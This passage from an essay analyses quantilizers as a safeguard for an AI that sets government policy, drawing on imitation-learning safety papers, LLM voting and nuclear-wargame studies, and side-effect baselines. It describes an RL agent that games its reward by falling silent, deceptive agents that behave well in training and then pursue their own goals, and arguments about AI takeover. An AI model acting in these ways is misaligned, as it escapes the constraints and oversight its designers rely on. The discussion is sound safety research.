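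Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that a particular government will raise the pension age to 67. At q = 0.1, the remaining 0.1% of the distribution can make up at most 1% of what the quantilizer chooses from, so at least 99% of the time it does what the government would have done. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer might choose entirely from that 0.1%. If the government was in fact certain to choose 67, that 0.1% consists of the model's mistakes, so lowering q this far could make the quantilizer choose only among them.

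A commenter in the same discussion replied that people fail to choose many plans only because they didn't happen to think of them. Designers could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the resulting actions, for example by reordering the list of options, making the room slightly warmer, or having the person think of some random words first. The commenter admitted that this was not a great answer and that it can go wrong. For example, changing the temperature makes a decision about whether to wear a jacket worse.

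The reply works fairly well for governments as long as the variations change only who decides and what comes to mind. Cabinets and their decisions depend on accidents such as a marginal seat, an illness or the order of papers in a minister's folder. A model could predict pension policy under 1,000 different cabinets drawn from the same parliament, with the same budget and population. Little of the difference between the drafts would come from errors in the model.

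Variations that change the facts are more dangerous. If one variation in 1,000 includes a false report of an imminent attack, about one draft in 1,000 may be a plan for war. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that share to 10% if war plans score highly, as they might if the score rewards readiness. Designers can't always separate the two kinds of variation, because a government's beliefs about the facts are partly accidental.

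The designers' choice of variations determines how rare each policy is. A policy drafted by one cabinet in 1,000 has a base probability of 0.1%, but it may become ten times as common if the designers add more eccentric cabinets. The limit on catastrophic policies therefore depends on a judgment about which variations are realistic, and the designers cannot get that judgment from the historical record.

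### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans probably would not take control and then let humanity die out. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from the people it copies, and an advanced one will probably imitate well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction, so an imitator that did these things would be a poor imitation on both counts.

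They conclude that anyone who expects the opposite needs a very careful argument, and they reply to six arguments by other writers on AI risk. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator takes over the imitator's behaviour for its own purposes.

Two of the arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The first is that good prediction requires a component that decides where to direct attention, that this component has a goal, and that the best way to achieve most goals is to seize control of humanity first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest account of its situation is that they affect nothing else, so it has no reason to plan for the outside world. The second argument is that a system that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen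 and Hutter reply that a subroutine that reasons this way only returns a plan, and that the argument gives no reason why any part of the imitator would carry it out.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original argument concerned other kinds of learning. In an imitator, the scheming part would be useful during training only for approving the output of the part that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with it. They concede that this reply depends on how engineers build the network and is not conclusive.

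The researcher David Krueger argued that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all its data, and no person has ever acted optimally in the sense of taking over the world to guarantee a result. Even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from such behavior.

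AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the model might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a false prediction at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter consider this hypothesis needlessly complicated, because a simpler one has the data coming from the same source without any broadcasters. Writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that believes it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author could describe a takeover but could not write a plan that would work in the real world, so an imitation of that author could not write one either.

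These replies are persuasive for a system that only imitates. Cohen and Hutter contrast such systems with long-term planning agents, which they consider dangerous. When q is below 1, a quantilizer ranks the imitator's outputs by their consequences, so the replies no longer cover the whole system.

### From a person to a government with total power

The claim that no human has gained total control is much less reassuring when the designers give the AI control from the start. Cohen and Hutter's imitator would have to seize power, which people have not managed to do on a world scale. A governing AI already has power, so the relevant evidence is how people behave when hardly anyone can stop them. China's leaders were close to that position, within one country, during the Great Leap famine.

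The claim that few people would accept extinction applies better to governments than to individuals, since no government has made extinction its aim. But nuclear-armed states accept some risk of destroying much of civilization in order to deter attack, and an accurate imitator would accept a similar risk. It would also cause wars, famines and mass killings at rates similar to those in the historical record. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction and does not cover these lesser catastrophes.

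There are also fewer examples of governments than of individual people. More than 100 billion people have lived, though none has controlled all of humanity, while the V-Dem dataset covers only about 25,000 country-years. In nearly all of those years, rivals, neighbours or creditors limited what the government could do, so the data are poor evidence about a government without such limits.

Governments also write many of their documents expecting someone to resist them. A finance ministry may ask for a 12% spending cut because it expects the other ministries to bargain it down to 4%. A model trained on the ministry's papers would learn to propose 12%. If the governing AI enacted that proposal, the full cut would take effect, even though 12% was reasonable only as an opening offer. Designers could train the model on enacted laws instead, but those are compromises whose terms also depend on the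 strength of the other side.

An imitator may also be more capable than anyone it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on almost all available text, which gives the models broader knowledge than any individual has. With software tools, fast search and many running copies, an imitator could plan and act in ways that no human could. In government, such a system might draft ordinary regulations thousands of times faster than courts and journalists can read them, even if each regulation is a faithful imitation.

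### Imitators in unprecedented situations

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) studies what happens when an optimizing agent has to stay close to an imitator. Its main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human record. The imitator starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then rules out or downgrades the programs that fit the record badly.

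1. Take any program that explains how the humans have behaved so far.
2. Write a second program that behaves the same way until some event that has never happened. After that event, it pursues the agent's score almost as effectively as possible.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the score, the event, one further number and a few lines of search code.
4. The imitator therefore gives the second program at least 1/2^Δ of the first one's weight. The event has not yet happened, so both programs fit the record equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.
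5. When the event happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least 1/2^Δ to all-out pursuit of the score, even if the humans it copied would never behave that way.

More data helps very slowly. As the record gets longer, simple unprecedented events become harder to find, so Δ has to grow. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

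The governing AI taking office is one very simple unprecedented event for a society. All of the AI's decisions would come after it, so no human record could show directly how people behave in that situation.

The theorem is less damaging to a quantilizer than to an agent that faces only a limit on KL divergence. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives all-out pursuit a probability of about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise that probability to at most one in 100,000 for a single decision.

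The protection can disappear over a series of decisions. Suppose the imitator assigns a one in a million probability to the government it is predicting secretly pursuing the score regardless of the consequences. Each year there is some step that such a government would certainly take and that an ordinary government would take 10% of the time. If the step scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can take it with certainty. Each such step makes a score-pursuing government ten times more likely relative to an ordinary one, so after six years the imitator assigns them equal probability. In the seventh year it assigns a probability of about 50% to a step that no ordinary government would take, and the quantilizer can choose that step too.

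Hiding the AI's past decisions from the imitator would not prevent this, because the state of the country would still reveal them. A model that could not see the state of the country would be useless for making policy.

A related problem arises even in familiar situations. Training penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to what humans do, but does little to stop the model from giving some probability to things they never do. If officials never choose a certain policy and the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, this adds only about 0.0001 to the usual measure of training error. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that probability to 1%.

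### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which served as both the imitator and a simulated student. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations of up to 256 tokens (pieces of words), with a higher reward the more positive a separate program judged the student's replies to be. Over a conversation, the agent could depart from the base model by at most a fixed amount, either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000.

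The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few exchanges, because once the conversation contained several silences, the base model predicted more of them. When the agent was allowed to diverge further, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges, which again added to the divergence roughly once.

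Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. It also judged the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who kept responding with silence, so the agent probably differed more from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

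The paper acknowledges that Mixtral is not the ideal imitator described in the theorem, and that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best strategy. The analysis also leaves out one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Still, the result shows how an agent can change a model's expectations early in a conversation and then exploit them with little additional KL divergence.

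A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln(1/q) when no action straddles the cutoff. At q = 0.1, this is 2.3 nats per decision. A governing AI that made five such decisions in a row could reach a total divergence of 11.5 nats, more than the smaller of the two KL budgets in the experiment.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any explanation the imitator still considers plausible. Suppose that under three plausible explanations of a government's conduct, the probability of an emergency decree is 30%, 20% and 0%, and the probability of ordinary legislation is 70%, 80% and 100%. The cautious imitator gives the decree 0% and ordinary legislation 70%. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks the humans what to do.

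If the true explanation of the humans' behaviour is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans would. A limit on departures from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on departures from the humans. A quantilizer, for example, would be at most 1/q times as likely to take any action as the real government, provided that it uses the leftover probability to ask for help instead of spreading it over the actions.

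In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) analyzed an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do. They proved that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely, within a calculable bound, when the imitator is in charge. The imitator asks often at first, but the sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite, so its questions become rare.

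No one knows how to build this method at a useful scale, because exact calculation is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small group of models as a substitute where catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the group covers all the important explanations. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI can surpass people.

The imitator would query humans most often in unfamiliar crises, when they have the least time to answer. A human government would have to be kept in practice for its answers to be useful. Someone would also have to choose whom to query, since a prime minister, a supreme court and a referendum might give three different answers to the same question.

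### Simulated voters and legislators

The closest evidence on how well models imitate governments comes from studies that prompt general-purpose language models to play political roles. These studies did not train models on government records, so they may understate how well a purpose-built model could do.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models used the social and demographic profiles of individual Czech voters to predict each voter's probability of choosing each party. Added together, the predictions came close to the official results of the 2021 parliamentary election and reproduced the known blocs of parties. The researchers did not supply electoral statistics, but the results had been public for years and may have been in the models' training text. They attribute the success to statistical regularities in text rather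 than causal reasoning, so the models may be less reliable at predicting how people would vote under an unfamiliar policy.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated individual politicians. They collected 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 major proposals from 2024. For each vote, they gave a model the member's name, age, country, party and other details, along with anonymized speeches from the debate, and asked it to vote in favour, vote against or abstain.

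The best model was the largest version of Llama 3 tested, with an F1 score of 0.793. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of the real votes it found.) Always predicting a vote in favour scored 0.666. The model correctly predicted a political group's majority position 86% of the time, and it gave the same vote in all three runs in about 87% of cases.

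The errors were systematic:

- The model almost never abstained, though about 6% of the real votes were abstentions.
- It predicted too many votes in favour. Without a politician's identity to imitate, it supported all but four of the 47 proposals.
- It was most accurate for centrist and centre-left groups and least accurate for groups at the edges of the political spectrum.
- Members of the same party agreed with one another slightly more than they do in reality.

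Simulated politicians hardly ever abstain, and Kreutner and colleagues suggest this may be because they face no consequences for defying their group and take no part in coalition tactics. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side, simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups changed their votes much more than centrists did. Their positions seemed to depend more on the speeches the model was given than on the character it was playing.

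A simulated legislature that approves too many bills would be a poor base distribution, because much of the protection in parliamentary government comes from rejecting bills. If real members reject three out of four harmful bills and simulated members reject only half, twice as many harmful bills pass. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better overall, but a high average score would not rule out this kind of error.

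### Simulated leaders in nuclear crises

Early tests of language models in wargames found that they tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one where eight simulated countries chose among 27 actions over a 14-day crisis. The models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. More recent studies have used newer models and more detailed designs.

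In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each leader also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. The figures below are the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

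| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, so only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Deadlines also seemed to matter, since GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

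In about 650 choices, no model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions of some kind. Real leaders do make them. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States privately agreed to remove its own from Turkey. If a model gave such an option zero probability, a quantilizer that used the model as its base distribution could never choose it. An imitator can therefore be more dangerous than the governments it imitates if it leaves out a peaceful action that they sometimes take.

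A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), separated the models' tendencies from the effects of wording. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying which country was deciding and how the question described the danger. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

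In scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Switching from ERNIE to GLM makes nuclear options almost three times as common, which is about the largest increase a quantilizer with q = 0.35 could cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most polarized, choosing no escalation 58% of the time and nuclear use 1.9% of the time. If its answers were the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the chance of nuclear use to 19% per crisis, and one with q = 0.01 could choose nuclear use every time.

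All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, so the determinism puzzle is not a practical problem for these models. But this variety doesn't seem to come from the accidents that make real governments unpredictable. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the deciding country was North Korea, and three chose them more often when the question added that the country's survival was at stake. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, and that they cannot assess this with their design because no answer counts as correct.

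These were chat models answering multiple-choice questions or playing a game with a winner, not imitating real cabinets. A model trained on diplomatic archives might behave more cautiously, but designers could not check this directly because the archives contain very few crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons.

### Biases the model would inherit

Even a highly accurate imitator would copy some governments more than others. Suppose one country publishes 50,000 pages of law and official reports a year and another publishes 500. If every page has equal weight in training, the first country supplies 99% of the training data on the two. The second may be a small state with better ways of managing fisheries or settling land disputes. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that the quality of simulated public opinion varies by region and demographic group, with persistent errors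 for underrepresented groups. Designers could give each country equal weight, but a model trained on only a few pages from a country would fill the gaps with what it had learned about others.

Official papers also record only part of what officials do. A minister's public reason for a policy may not be the real one, and intelligence assessments often stay secret for decades. Restraint leaves even less of a trace. If an official receives an unlawful order and leaves it in a drawer until the minister forgets about it, the archive contains the order but no record of the refusal. A model trained on the archive would learn to issue such orders but not to ignore them.

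Elected governments tend to favour measures that show benefits before the next election, and an imitator would learn that habit although it never faces an election. Quantilization could correct some of this if the score gave proper weight to later decades. But if only one draft in 200 accounts for effects fifty years ahead, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose such a draft at most 5% of the time. Choosing them more often would require a lower q, which would raise the ceiling on every other risk, or training on institutions with longer horizons, such as central banks and pension funds. But their papers cover few of the decisions a government has to make.

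The imitator would be least reliable on questions without precedent. Its predictions would then depend on which familiar case the new one resembles in the training text, and small changes in the description could change the answer. Asked about rules for a newly invented organism, it might draw on farm regulation if the question mentions crops and on weapons control if it mentions toxins. Its drafts would be equally fluent in both cases, so a reader could not tell from the drafts how little evidence supported them.

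## The status quo as the base distribution

Designers could start from the society the AI will govern, rather than imitate human governments in general. People already live under that society's policies and can complain about them. "The status quo" can mean three different base distributions. The first keeps today's policies exactly as they are. The second is a forecast of what the society would do without the AI, with a probability for each policy. The third allows any policy that differs only slightly from today's.

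If the base distribution is the status quo, it assigns probability 1 to keeping today's policies. An AI that draws 1,000 candidates gets 1,000 copies of the same policy, so it carries out that policy whichever 100 it keeps. Ranking has no effect at any value of q, so the AI's intelligence doesn't change the outcome. The society still bears the hidden costs of its current policies.

It can also be hard to define what keeping today's policies means. A state pension of £200 a week loses about a third of its purchasing power after ten years of 4% inflation, so designers have to decide whether to preserve the sum or its purchasing power. Laws with expiry dates raise a similar question. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, calculated that a tax and spending bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. It measured the bill against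 existing law, under which many tax cuts from 2017 were about to expire. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which the cuts continued, and on that measure the bill reduced deficits.

A forecast and a set of small changes both give a quantilizer many options to rank. But designers still have to choose a starting date and decide whether the AI's past decisions count as part of the status quo.

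### Baselines in research on side effects

AI researchers met these questions when they tried to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had told them to avoid, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. One approach gives the agent

reward − β × (distance of the present state from a baseline state)

where β sets how much the distance matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds. They mention quantilization as another method that helps to prevent side effects, but point out that it provides no way to measure them. Carrying their results over to a government is an extrapolation, though both a penalty and a base distribution depend on what designers choose to keep the AI close to.

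The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly with or without touching the dish. When penalized for distance from this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three distance measures, because a person eating it would irreversibly change the world from its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. A governing AI tied to the state of society on its first day might similarly try to stop young people from leaving farming villages, even though nobody in government had decided that they should leave.

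The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never done anything. Villagers who leave of their own accord would also have left in the baseline, so the AI has no reason to stop them. But in one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off. Under several of the penalties for deviating from the baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Such a penalty might push a governing AI that ended a disease by vaccination to cut ambulance services until deaths returned to their baseline level.

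A quantilizer isn't penalized, so it has no such incentive to undo its own work. But if the designers cap the probability of outcomes, a forecast can have a similar effect. Suppose the forecast gives a 1% chance that deaths from the disease will fall to zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can then bring this about at most 10% of the time, even if it has a safe vaccine.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent skipped only its latest action. It avoided both interference and offsetting in all the tests, but it handles harm already under way poorly. The simplest version misses delayed effects, because once the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break by default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one following the agent's action and one following inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either. This comparison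 detects the delayed break, but in a later forum post Krakovna shows that a problem remains. Suppose a car has accelerated towards a crossing and will run over a pedestrian unless it brakes. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, but the collision is then the default, so the agent gains nothing by stopping.

The equivalent for a governing AI might be neglecting a dam. Suppose the AI cancels a year's maintenance to fund something that scores higher, and the penalty for the expected flood is too small to prevent this. In later years the flood counts as what would happen anyway, so the AI has no further reason to repair the dam. A forecast has the same defect if it restarts each year from the society as the AI has left it.

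Flo, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, describes a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Krakovna prefers to keep the baseline in which the agent never acted and change the reward so that the agent earns it only while the task stays done. A governing AI would score points for each year in which people are free of the disease, and none for launching the vaccination programme. It would then lose points by bringing back the deaths it had prevented. This solution relies heavily on the proxy score, and the reason for using a quantilizer was that the score leaves things out.

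A commenter asked whether the baseline ought to reflect what should happen. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes only what happens by default, and is meant to avoid blaming the agent for things it did not cause. Another commenter in the discussion proposed training a "dumber" policy that captures what normally happens and letting the agent improve on it. This is very close to a quantilizer whose base distribution is ordinary behavior.

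Doing nothing is also a poor default for a state. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no harm compared with a crash, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. A government that did nothing would stop paying nurses and let its treaties lapse, and almost any policy would look harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that suits every task. The forecast is an attempt to define one for a government.

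### What a forecast looks like in budget data

Public budgets illustrate the shape of such a forecast well because governments publish them in numbers every year. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared yearly changes in spending across European and North American countries. Most changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and fewer were moderate than a bell curve would predict. They concluded that the distribution follows a power law, as the sizes of large wars do.

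Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Governments ignore most problems most of the time, so last year's figure carries over with a small adjustment. Pressure builds until an issue gets attention, and then spending jumps.

The weight of the tails is less certain. The traditional measure is L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a bell curve and approaches 1 when a few extreme values account for nearly all the variation. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a recent debate over whether this is the best measure. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, the usual evidence for a power law, can mislead. The pattern of many small changes and a few huge ones does not depend on the exact formula, but the risk at a low q does, because a low q draws from the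 part of the curve with the fewest observations.

In this example, a quantilizer keeps only the top few percent of a forecast for one budget line, and the score rises with spending on that line. Half of all forecast changes are smaller than 1.6% in either direction, and the chance of a change larger than x falls roughly as 1/x² when x is large. The bell curve in the table also puts half of all changes within 1.6%.

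| q | Average rise, heavy-tailed forecast | Average rise, bell curve | Share of kept changes above 20%, heavy-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 28% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 8.2% | 100% |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly doubles the average change with a bell curve and multiplies it by more than ten with the heavy-tailed forecast. At q = 0.01, about half of the AI's choices would be the kind of jump that makes up one in 200 of the society's own decisions.

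The effect does not require a score that rewards spending. A tiny change scores close to zero whether it is wise or foolish, because its effects are tiny. Large changes therefore fill both ends of the ranking, and a quantilizer picks from the high-scoring end. A society that mostly makes small adjustments would get an AI that mostly makes drastic ones, even though they all came from a faithful forecast of the society's own behaviour. Designers would also know least about the hidden harms of these drastic changes, because they had seen so few.

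An AI that draws policies from a forecast can also pick a drastic policy without the reason for it. When defence budgets have jumped by 40%, the cause has usually been a war. If the forecast for next year includes a small chance of war, it also includes a small chance of such a jump, and an AI that draws only a budget from it can pick the jump when there is no war. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the AI draw policies that include their conditions, such as "raise defence spending by 40% if attacked".

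### The case for small steps

Cutting off the tail gives a base distribution of small changes to today's policies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case for governing this way in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He argued that administrators cannot list all their values and all the possible policies and then work out the best one. Instead, they compare a few options that differ a little from the policy in force, try one, and correct it when it goes wrong. They need to predict only the effects of the difference, and they can learn a good deal about those effects from similar past steps.

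Karl Popper had reached a similar view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a society to a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which reforms one institution at a time. When a piecemeal reform fails, the damage is limited and people can still tell what caused it, which they can't do when everything has changed at once. Popper also thought people agree more easily about which evils are most urgent than about what an ideal society would be.

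Both arguments suit a quantilizer because they concern harms that nobody foresaw. If hidden harm grows with the square of the size of a change, one cut of 20% does 400 units of harm, while ten cuts of 2% do 4 units each, or 40 in total. This assumes that people adapt between cuts, since otherwise the tenth cut would affect a society already weakened by the first nine.

Calling a policy change "small" requires a measure of size, and research on side effects shows how such a measure can go wrong. The simplest one Krakovna and colleagues tested depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. It gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred, and demolishing one historic building would count the same as demolishing a city. Their own measure, relative reachability, distinguishes these cases by averaging, over all possible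 states, how much harder each has become to reach. Computing it exactly is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world.

Small changes in a rule can also have large effects. Measles stops spreading when about 95% of people are immune, so a fall in vaccination from 95% to 90% can matter more than a fall from 60% to 50%. Changing "with" to "without" in a law could let police detain people without charge, and the amendment would pass a test that measures only how much of the text changed.

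Lindblom's argument also relied on a feature of democratic politics that a governing AI might remove. He thought an administrator could safely neglect some consequence of a policy because another agency or interest group would usually be watching for it and would object. If the farm ministry overlooked a policy's effect on rivers, for example, the fishing lobby would notice. If one AI sets all policy, the lobbies may still exist, but no separate ministry will represent them.

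### Injustice and emergencies

A status quo base distribution makes the society's existing wrongs part of the reference point. In 1850, about one person in seven in the United States was enslaved. A base distribution of small changes to American law that year would have contained slightly harsher or milder slave codes. One based on a forecast for the following year would have given national abolition a tiny probability. If that probability were one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have chosen abolition at most 1% of the time. The safety guarantee doesn't help either, because slavery was already in the base distribution.

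Incrementalists can answer that small steps add up, and Lindblom later argued that a quick series of them can change a society faster than an occasional large reform. But the steps need a direction, and a quantilizer gets its direction from the score. A score written in 1850 by people who did not count enslaved people's interests would not have favored steps towards abolition. *No Easy Eutopia*, by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, includes ongoing moral catastrophes in its case that a very good society is a fragile achievement. If today's societies contain such a catastrophe without recognizing it, a base distribution built around them contains it too.

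Staying close to current policy can also be dangerous. An epidemic that doubles every three days turns 100 cases into about 100,000 in a month, and a government that may tighten its rules only slightly each week will fail to contain it. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps work only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. In a society that has just handed its government to a superintelligent AI, the means would clearly have changed, and the problems probably would have too.

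A forecast does better in an emergency because it includes the drastic measures that human governments take in one, but only with the probability that governments would take them. If nine governments in ten would close the schools too late, closing them in time has a base probability of 10%, and q = 0.1 is just low enough to make the AI certain to choose it.

### The reversal test

People may also prefer the status quo for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one study it cites, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheap, unreliable service. Among those used to the unreliable service, 58.3%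 chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to any quantity that can go up or down. People who think that raising it would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be bad too. If they think so, they should explain why the present value happens to be the best one nearby. Only a few of the possible values can be better than all their neighbours, so without an explanation the most likely cause of their view is bias towards the status quo. Bostrom and Ord developed the test for human enhancement, but they say it applies to other reforms.

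Designers could apply the reversal test to every number in the base distribution. Suppose they centre prison sentences for burglary on the present average of two years, with small changes either way. If they believe that both 18 months and 30 months would be worse, the test requires them to explain why two years is right. If they cannot, they have a reason to widen the range.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to meet the burden of defending the status quo. The first is that natural selection may have tuned a trait, such as the ratio of heart size to body size. The second is the cost of changing over, as when the United States keeps its old units of measurement although few people doubt that the metric system is better. The third is the risk that the losses from a change outweigh the gains. The fourth is the moral view that only benefits to people who will exist anyway count. The evolutionary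 argument resembles the argument from tradition, but laws have had far less time and far fewer trials than biological traits such as heart size.

For a quantilizer, the argument that matters is about risk. Designers can justify centring the distribution on two years if they believe they know more about the hidden harms of sentences near two years than of those far away, even if they don't believe two years is best. The reversal test does little to undermine that belief, although Bostrom and Ord warn that uncertainty alone does not favour any option, because unforeseen gains may be as large as unforeseen losses. But designers who rely on the quantilizer's guarantee are trying to limit the worst case, so they may reasonably give unforeseen losses more weight.

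Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test addresses both transition costs and risk. A version for government could use voter turnout. An illness threatens to cut turnout from 60% to 50% by keeping people at home, so the government introduces weekend voting, which keeps turnout at 60%. The illness then passes and, with weekend voting still in place, turnout starts to rise towards 70%. Hardly anyone would abolish weekend voting to return turnout to 60%. If so, there is a strong case that introducing it would have been good even without the illness. The test works by contrasting two meanings of the status quo, the present value and whatever results if nobody intervenes. The same distinction separates freezing today's policies from forecasting tomorrow's.

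Critics have replied that a preference for the status quo can be sound. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses a theory on which it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist over equally good replacements. On this view, someone could reasonably refuse to swap an old language for a new one with just as rich a literature. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value.

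Nebel's argument seems to belong in the score more than in the base distribution, because it supports extra weight for existing things that are valuable, while a base distribution centred on the present protects worthless things too. Janhonen's suggestion would support the base distribution directly, but it is a conjecture, and an instinct that served small groups well may be a poor guide to national policy. Bostrom and Ord noted that their test may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, perhaps because people have more experience with economic changes and are less biased about them.

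### Rebasing

A base distribution fixed when the AI starts setting policy goes out of date. One drawn up in 1990 would have included no policies on social media or gene editing. The obvious remedy is to draw up a new one from the AI's own recent policies.

Each rebasing multiplies the largest possible probability ratio by 1/q, because the next draw starts from the raised probabilities. After five rebasings at q = 0.1, a policy can be 10⁵ times as likely under the base distribution as it was originally.

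| Number of rebasings | Highest share of catastrophic policies in the base distribution | Highest chance that the AI picks one at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

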